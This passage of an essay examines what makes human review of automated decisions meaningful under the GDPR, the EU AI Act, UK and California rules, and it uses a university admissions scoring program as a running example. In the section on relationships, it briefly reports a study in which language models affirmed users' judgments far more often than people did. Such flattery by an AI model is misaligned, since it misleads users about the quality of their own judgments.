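If "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid the article by having a person push a button to approve each decision. The authorities therefore added in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They say the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the article contains none of these conditions.

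Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local councils, distinguishes two points at which human review can matter. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and data protection law can also require an organisation to provide human review. If Unica examines an application properly before the university rejects it, Article 22 does not apply. If the program rejects the applicant by itself under one of the exceptions, he may still be entitled to have somebody like Unica look at his case afterwards.

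### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that calculated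 it would not have had to explain it.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude from the judgment that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise, as long as the software's result was decisive. On this reading, giving Unica the authority to overrule scores is not enough, because a court could still treat the score as the decision if she nearly always confirms it.

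The judgment may not reach that far. It concerned two organisations that could each hold the other responsible, whereas a university that runs its own scoring program is responsible for both the score and the rejection. A high rate of agreement also does not prove that a reviewer relied on the software. But a careful reviewer's work can look the same as that of someone who simply accepts the software's output, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a human really made a decision. The university would be in a better position if Unica recorded her own assessment of some applicants before she saw their scores.

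Where Article 22 applies, the organisation must also give people meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. Rijo reports that a company invoking a trade secret must put its claim before an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. This could also help reviewers, because a university that must explain Alexa's score to her will have to obtain an explanation that it can also give to Unica.

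### What makes an intervention meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make the requirement more concrete. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft for public consultation, is a guide for people who design or carry out reviews. The right arrangement depends on the case, so the guide is not meant as a checklist.

A reviewer should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores. If she cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority gives the example of fraud software that flags an amount that is exceptionally high because somebody misplaced a comma. In another example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a person sees that he was at the dentist. Unica could not make corrections like these if her screen showed only the three numbers that the program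 had already used.

A competent reviewer must be able to make the decision herself and understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. The authority suggests that her training also cover how often the algorithm makes mistakes and which groups it may flag more frequently. If no single person can master both the subject and the software, the organisation can form a team. The document also cites an Austrian court ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically.

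Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the context, but it warns that an intervention becomes less meaningful the less time the reviewer has. Daily quotas are one sign that reviewers may have too little time. A test with real reviewers before the system goes into use should establish how long a case takes.

A reviewer must also be allowed to overrule the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. The document describes a manager who sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the record. In a real case from Poland, a handbook told employment office staff that the system would log every correction they made. They rarely corrected anything because they feared punishment for mistakes.

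Independence is harder to secure, because a reviewer can be free to disagree and still let the software shape her opinion. A red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" influences how she reads everything afterwards. The authority also describes a recruiter who finds a candidate unconvincing as a leader in an interview, then begins to doubt that judgment when software gives the candidate's leadership a 9 based on the cover letter. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output and then compare the two. Another is to mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is suspect.

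The employer's interests can also threaten fair review. In one of the document's examples, a firm that handles claims for insurers instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even with all the time and training they need, these reviewers may not be able to review anything fairly.

The document is more useful for designing a review than for judging one, because it does not specify how many of its conditions an organisation can fail before a decision becomes "solely automated". If Unica had full authority and good training but only two minutes per file, the university's lawyers would have to guess whether the decisions were solely automated.

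### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the same authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts if ratings stayed low. The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

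Reuters journalist Toby Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software could flag a driver for suspected fraud if the driver appeared to have taken a detour to inflate the fare or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Either can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, which a person could have asked about.

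The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, gives the reasoning on Article 22. The deactivations involved a "complete absence of human intervention", and they affected drivers significantly because drivers cannot earn money through the platform while their accounts are blocked.

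Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies included human reviews and ways to challenge a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company has stopped the practices that the authority objected to and has appealed the fine. No court has given a final judgment.

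The fine may be reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. According to a May 2026 analysis cited in the article, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, nearly 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then.

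Because the authority found no human involvement, its decision gives little guidance on how good a review has to be. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the authority also expected any human review to be effective and capable of changing the outcome, but this is a legal commentator's account, not the authority's own wording. A 2023 judgment by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is more informative. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed certain deactivations for suspected fraud, but the court treated the deactivations as automated decisions because Uber had not shown that the staff's contribution was more than symbolic.

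The case also shows that the person has to act before a decision takes effect. A driver who can challenge a suspension has a switch, but he may have lost a week's income before anyone reverses the decision. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22 therefore requires a gate unless one of the exceptions applies.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 of the GDPR into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, an organisation could then let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision.

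### What the AI Act requires of developers and users

Article 22 applies to any software, however simple, and covers single decisions. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and sets its strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, credit scoring and public services. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in such areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both dates.

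Under Article 14, the provider, who develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable reviewers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
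- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also suspend the system and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights. Neither article mentions time. A reviewer with thirty seconds per file arguably lacks "necessary support", but a deployer can argue that "support" means a help desk.

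A provider can avoid these duties by deciding for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only assists a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because people may rely too much on a system that is only supposed to assist them. But the Act always treats a system in one of the sensitive areas as high-risk if it profiles people, which includes predicting how somebody will perform, as Unica's program does.

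### The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think the duty to raise awareness of the bias is misplaced because it falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. They suggest reading the two articles together, so that a deployer must also raise awareness of the bias to the extent that it controls the causes.

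Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that making reviewers aware of their bias is the right goal. A warning on a reviewer's screen may make her aware without changing what she does, as happened when researchers warned professionals in Italy and Germany about a discriminatory system. Other measures, such as halving her workload, may reduce her bias without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider has to find out whether its measures work and can't just add a paragraph to the manual, as some may be tempted to do.

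The Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite bias, although people can also trust software too little. A cautious provider might therefore design its system so that reviewers reject too many of its results. The provider would avoid complaints about automation bias, but the deployer would have to deal with the mistakes, and some applicants would lose places they deserved.

Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision does not show that a reviewer was biased, and researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for instance, use time stamps to check how long the reviewer spent on each case.

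An expert would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example the paper takes from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring system states that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. But the employer may still find it fair, and courts applying EU discrimination law have relied more on context than on statistics. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer who approves the list has made a mistake.

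Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. That would keep the rules up to date, but a small provider might struggle to know what it must do as the research changes. Standards could also regulate conditions an inspector can check, such as how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

### Britain permits more and defines more

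The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, effective 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The British text therefore includes a condition that EU regulators had to supply in guidelines. It does not say what makes involvement meaningful, except that any assessment must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

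The consequences are milder than before, however, because British organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. A British university could therefore let its program reject applicants without Unica, provided that rejected applicants could ask for her to intervene.

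Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", according to Computer Weekly. The change may also have an advantage, because an organisation that no longer needs a person's signature to use its software has less reason to employ someone merely to sign. But the new safeguards help only people who know about them. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention.

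Some organisations do not realise that the rules apply to them. Britain's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator concluded many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

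Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger protection in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop "is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

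Opinions differ on whether this needs a new law. The committee recommended an AI Bill and a single regulator, but the data protection regulator told it that the problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The recommendations have no legal force. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) gives 14 November as the deadline for the government's reply.

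### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations define human involvement. They cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education and employment. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people about the software and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

A business avoids these duties if a human is involved in the decision. For this involvement to count under the regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

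This is clearer than the British text, and it rules out a reviewer who looks only at the score. It still doesn't address the reviewers' time or independence. A business could train its reviewers well, give them every document and full authority, and still expect sixty decisions an hour. If someone objected that nobody can "analyse" a file in a minute, the business would probably reply that most files are simple.

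The table compares what each rule requires of the reviewer. "Open" means that the rule demands meaningful involvement without specifying this element.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, text of Article 22 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draft guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no minimum | Yes |
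| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as "support" | Only awareness of automation bias |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| California's regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Does the law require a fairness monitor?

Biewer and colleagues claim that the law requires fairness monitoring when human oversight would not be effective without it. They wrote in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, but the final text supports much of their reasoning. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, partly to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A reviewer cannot protect that right if she cannot tell a fair score from an unfair one. If she needs a monitor to tell them apart, the provider has to supply it.

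The argument depends on the law requiring human oversight to be effective, as Laux and Ruschemeier maintain it does. If a provider could comply by explaining the system and warning about automation bias, it would not matter that Unica still missed the unfair scores.

Even if effectiveness is the standard, there will usually be alternatives to a monitor. The university's program is simple enough for its developers to check every possible applicant in advance, or replace it with a formula that Unica can follow. The duties in Article 14 are also subject to proportionality. A provider that follows the official technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so if those standards do not mention monitors, it will be hard to show that the provider needed one.

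Nobody has yet shown that a monitor of this kind makes real reviewers effective, so a regulator can hardly demand one as the only solution. If no available tool makes oversight of a system effective, Article 14 bars the provider from selling the system for that use. The claim of Biewer and colleagues is therefore right as a conditional, but it will seldom mean that anyone has to buy a monitor.

Relying on a monitor could even leave the university in breach of a different rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to each decision. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,096 applicants score below the threshold and Unica examines only the few whom the monitor flags. This may well meet the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight of the program as a whole. But for nearly all the rejected applicants, one program calculated the score, another checked it, and no person considered the case. To avoid solely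 automated decisions, Unica would have to look at all 3,000 files, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

The university could instead rely on an exception. In their guidelines, the EU authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract. A university with 4,096 applications could make the same argument, though with less force. If the argument succeeded, the university would not need Unica to approve each rejection, but it would have to let every rejected applicant have a person reconsider the case.

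## Which responsibilities should go to reviewers and which to others?

The law divides some duties between a system's developer and the organisation that uses it, but mostly leaves organisations to decide what their own staff should do. Researchers disagree about how much of this work should go to the reviewer. One fault in the admissions program can be used to test their answers.

Suppose twelve of the 4,096 applicants come from Alexa's university, which ranks 40th, and the program gives each of them 25 points too few. Three still pass the threshold of 60, and three would have missed it even with a correct score. The other six, including Alexa, miss it only because of the fault.

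### Make the institution justify the software first

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, would place most of the responsibility above the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies rely on, and the promise of checking makes it easier to adopt software that nobody should be using.

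One of Green's examples is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and Green thinks they were less responsible than the chief and the companies that supplied the system.

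Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. It would then assess how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm could decide mostly by itself, and too much human involvement might make the decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, people would decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist them only if research showed that it helped.

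If the agency wanted to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the oversight works, preferably by testing it first with lay people and then with the professionals who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for a local version is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

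This process would probably have saved the six applicants. A tester could enter the same grades and test result a hundred times, once for each place in the ranking, and see the score drop at 40th place. The developers could then fix the fault before anybody applied, which is better than Unica finding it afterwards.

She would still have some work to do. The fault could appear after approval, for instance when next year's ranking comes out or when somebody retrains the program. In Allegheny County, the wrong scores came from database queries that failed while the program was in use. Testing beforehand also cannot settle every question about whether a difference between two applicants is justified.

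Green's requirement also applies to Unica's role. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers with a fairness monitor reliably correct unfair scores, so the university could not cite Unica's review as its reason for thinking the program safe. It should adopt only a program that would be good enough without Unica, and employ her to deal with the mistakes that even a good program makes.

Green's claim about what people can do is the weaker of his two claims. In many of the experiments, reviewers had no information that the software lacked, and he acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County overrode many errors. His other claim doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform. Even a perfect reviewer could not make a program with an unjust purpose acceptable, and her good work might make the program harder to criticise.

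### Give people the parts they do better

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people who oversee a reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. So they recommend that people check only tasks in which they can outperform or complement the system. With few exceptions, they would keep software out of high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task, or at the part of it in question.

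On this view, the most dangerous program is one that is usually right but not reliable enough to go unchecked. Unica would stay alert if every third score were absurd, but she may stop looking if only one in a hundred is wrong, even though those mistakes still matter to 41 people.

Her work divides fairly well along these lines. The program calculates the scores, and the monitor finds suspicious differences faster than she could. She judges whether there is a good reason for them. If there isn't, software should count how many other applicants the same fault affects.

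But comparing overall accuracy would not reveal the fault. The twelve applicants are 0.3 per cent of the total, so even if the program were wrong about all of them, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points. It could easily be more accurate than people overall but much less accurate for one university.

Reviewers also differ. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) cites a study in which 10 per cent of judges outperformed an algorithm when they overrode its predictions, apparently because they used information it did not have. The university should therefore test each person it wants to appoint, since a task that suits one reviewer may not suit another.

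### Separate the single case from the system

Unica can correct Alexa's score but cannot repair the program. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many cases and changes the software or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

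In one example, software analyses recorded job interviews and rates each applicant from 0 to 100 per cent. It first transcribes what the applicant says, and the transcripts are worse if the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language is not English.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
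| Systemic | Technician | Changes in ratings across groups over time | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are really cases of unfairness | Warn the others, stop the software or suggest a solution |

If admissions followed this arrangement, Unica would correct Alexa's score and report it. A technician would find the other eleven applicants, and a compliance officer would consider whether the university had discriminated.

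When several people share oversight, each may wait for the others to act. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring example, they saw a risk that responsibility would be spread across two overseers, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. In the finished example, both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the software, but neither has a deadline. If Unica's report reaches both of them on a Thursday, each may assume that the other is dealing with it, and the rejection letters go out on Friday. One named person needs a duty to decide, and the letters should not be sent until that person has decided.

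Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, make a similar distinction with an employment office in mind. A strategic decision-maker chooses the software and the social goals it should serve, such as reducing unemployment. A practical decision-maker, for example a caseworker, sees the software's recommendation and decides what help a job seeker gets. The caseworker may know things the software doesn't, but may also be prejudiced or misunderstand the goals. If nothing limits the caseworker's power to override the software, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the results.

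Caseworkers can also undermine a shared goal together, even when each makes sensible corrections. The researchers illustrated this with 506 records of house prices in the Boston area. A model had to predict whether prices were above the median without favouring areas by their share of black residents or their property tax rate. When simulated local decision-makers corrected some predictions to match the true prices, accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but the measure of racial imbalance worsened from 6.65 to 7.99.

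The test used only about a hundred of the records, and the worsening could be due to chance. The model was also only 45 per cent accurate, which is worse than a coin toss. The experiment illustrates how such a conflict can arise but does not measure how common it is in real offices.

If two admissions reviewers each handled six of the twelve applicants, though, and only one noticed the fault, the university would treat identical applicants differently depending on who reviewed them. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers up-to-date statistics on decisions across the organisation. The strategist also needs information, above all about how the caseworkers actually decide.

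The two roles cannot be completely separate. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between specific policies. A faculty board may never have considered whether a missing thesis should count against an applicant until Unica asks about one. The board should answer with a rule for all applicants, and be prepared to change it if a later case shows that it was a bad rule.

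### Who talks to whom

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, an essay for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on relationships among people. She lists relationships among the professionals who use a system, between users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. She argues that professionals develop expertise through these relationships rather than simply possessing it.

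She worries that AI will replace some of them. Someone with a precise-looking score may see no need to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. That finding is about chatbots, so it would apply to Unica only if she discussed her cases with one.

The fault in the admissions program makes Banks's point plausible. A colleague might know who studies at Alexa's university, a developer could say which past students the program had learned from, and Alexa could explain her degree. Unica would have trouble finding out any of this alone.

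But good relationships do not determine who has to act. They can even make it harder to act, since it is awkward to demand that a friend's program be withdrawn. They are also hard for outsiders to inspect. A university can at least create opportunities for them, for instance by giving Unica a named developer who must answer her questions and an hour each week with other reviewers.

### Automate everything and let people appeal

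The university could instead let the program reject applicants by itself and have a person review only the cases of applicants who complain. This is the cheapest arrangement that still includes a person, but it relies on applicants to notice mistakes. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

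The seriousness of this objection depends on what the affected person can see. A driver who gets a parking fine from a city he has never visited knows at once that something is wrong. Alexa knows only that the university rejected her. She cannot know that an applicant from the university ranked just below hers would have scored 70 with the same results.

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the families alleged that about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal when the company denies a claim. If the six applicants were equally unlikely to appeal, and each decided independently, the chance of at least one appeal would be about 1.2 per cent. If one in ten rejected applicants appealed, it would be about 47 per cent. The official who heard the appeal would still need to compare the score with those of other universities, or she would see only a weak applicant who was unhappy about being rejected.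 Nobody appeals against a score that is too high, so appeals would never reveal the error in Eugene's.

An appeal can also help people who did not make one. If Alexa wins because the program marks down her university, the official should reopen the other eleven cases. The university that holds all the scores can find those people far more easily than they could discover the fault themselves.

Narayanan explains that organisations resist appeals because appeals require human labour, which the organisations wanted to save. He and Sayash Kapoor have repeatedly seen companies promise full automation when selling tools and then, when errors appear, point to fine print saying that a human makes the final decision. He imagines software that could handle some appeals itself, such as one from a person who can document that her data are wrong, and pass unfamiliar cases to a human. In August 2025, he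 thought such software was not close. A few months later, Utah began testing software meant to renew prescriptions by itself, although physicians still check its work in the first stage.

### A role that shrinks by stages

Utah's pilot programme, which began in December 2025, lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that the software checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals directly to a pharmacy. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

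The physician's role is meant to shrink as the software proves reliable. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the software's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent.

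At first, the physician must approve every renewal, but later the physician acts more like an auditor and may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug.

Doctronic's early results show why the first stage matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. A physician's disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong. But if physicians would object to 9 per cent of 10,000 later renewals, reviewers checking a 10 per cent sample would find about 90 of those 900, all after the prescriptions had gone out.

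Whether each stage begins should therefore depend on the results of the one before. Even if physicians find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That is 1.2 per cent after 250 patients and 0.24 per cent after 1,250.

Stages of this kind work better for common mistakes than for rare ones that all affect the same small group. If Unica checked 250 of the 4,096 applicants at random, there would be a 47 per cent chance that she checked none of the twelve. The university could reduce her random checks as evidence of the program's reliability grew, but she should continue to see every alert. The university should also return to the first stage whenever the developers retrain the program or the ranking changes, because the earlier results came from a different program or different data.

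### Oversight as a job

These proposals all assume that someone is willing to review decisions and can keep doing it well. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth asks how the role affects the person who has it, and calls the neglect of this question a time bomb for current plans to govern AI.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some early evidence from a series of workshops. Twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

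Most participants began by re-marking every answer, then decided that this was inefficient. They described feeling bored, tired, frustrated or useless. One participant looked for answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another tried to save students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better time than the rest of the group.

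The groups wanted to know what their job was, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted to do useful work and talk to other reviewers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because they thought it would tempt people to mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another designed a "Board of Shame" where reviewers could share odd or funny answers.

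Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying to produce twelve points for designers to consider. Some of the points conflict. For example, contact with the students may give the work meaning, but it may also make a reviewer feel responsible for more than she can handle. The workshops recorded how people felt and what they wanted, not how many errors they found, and nobody did the job for longer than 20 minutes. The participants were all between 20 and 32 and had hardly ever used AI for grading. Still, their boredom is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

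The university should therefore give Unica a list she can finish, with the borderline cases first. If it tells her to check the alerts and then "as many others as possible", she may go back to scoring everybody herself, as most participants did.

Varied work is harder to provide, because a good program leaves the reviewer with few interesting cases. She could spend part of the year on other admissions work, or hear appeals for a faculty whose applicants she did not review. That would also give her contact with applicants, since she otherwise sees only three numbers for each one.

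Unica's skill also needs protection. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it. Unica could assess 50 random files each year without seeing the scores, then compare her judgments with the program's. The same re-marking frustrated the workshop participants, but here it would be limited and would help maintain her skill. It would also provide an independent check on the program.

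### Dividing the work in the admissions office

No single proposal deals with the whole fault. Testing in advance would catch it most cheaply but misses what changes later. Unica can rescue the applicants whose alerts she sees, and an appeal can rescue somebody whom everyone else missed. A university could combine them like this:

| Duty | Who has it | Power that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the score is for and how much the ranking may count | Faculty board | Approve or refuse the program |
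| Test the program before each round and repair faults | Developers | Change the program, but not put it into use |
| Resolve alerts and near misses | Unica | Correct a result and hold back similar rejections |
| Look for patterns across applicants and groups | Data analyst | Hold back a batch of letters |
| Suspend or withdraw the program | Head of admissions | Stop its use for some applicants or all |
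| Decide whether a pattern may be discrimination | Equality officer | See past records and report to the board |
| Hear appeals | Reviewer from another faculty | Change any result, including Unica's |

Suppose a new ranking arrives after the developers have finished testing, so nobody notices the fault until the monitor flags Alexa. Unica follows the steps for a single case and finds that Alexa's score is too low. She lets Alexa through and holds back the rejection letters to all other applicants from Alexa's university. She can do this without anyone's permission, because a delay of a few days does little harm, while a wrong rejection may lead someone to accept a place elsewhere.

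The analyst then tests all hundred places in the ranking and finds that only the 40th is affected. The head of admissions has two working days to decide how to respond, and the letters stay on hold until he does. He could keep the program for the other 4,084 applicants and have staff assess the twelve by hand, which would take about two hours at ten minutes each. The developers repair the program and score everybody again, in case the repair has changed other results. Meanwhile, the equality officer checks whether the same thing happened in earlier years.

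Unica should not have the final say on withdrawing the program, because she sees only a few odd cases and may not know how stopping it would harm everyone else. The head of admissions sees the whole round, but he may have chosen the program himself and be reluctant to admit that it is faulty, so if he keeps using it against her advice, he should have to give the board his reasons in writing.

If the monitor misses all twelve cases, the university depends on an appeal. A reviewer other than Unica should hear it, because she would be judging her own work. That reviewer needs the same tools as Unica and must be able to reopen the other cases.

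This division also makes it easier to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Unica is responsible for an alert she never opened, but not for letters that the head of admissions released after Unica reported the fault. If the developers had time to test the new ranking and didn't, the applicants' complaint is against them and whoever let the round begin.

A small university may not have seven people to spare. Gaube and colleagues point out that their layers describe roles, so one person can fill several. For example, the analyst could also be the equality officer. A neighbouring university could also lend a reviewer for appeals.
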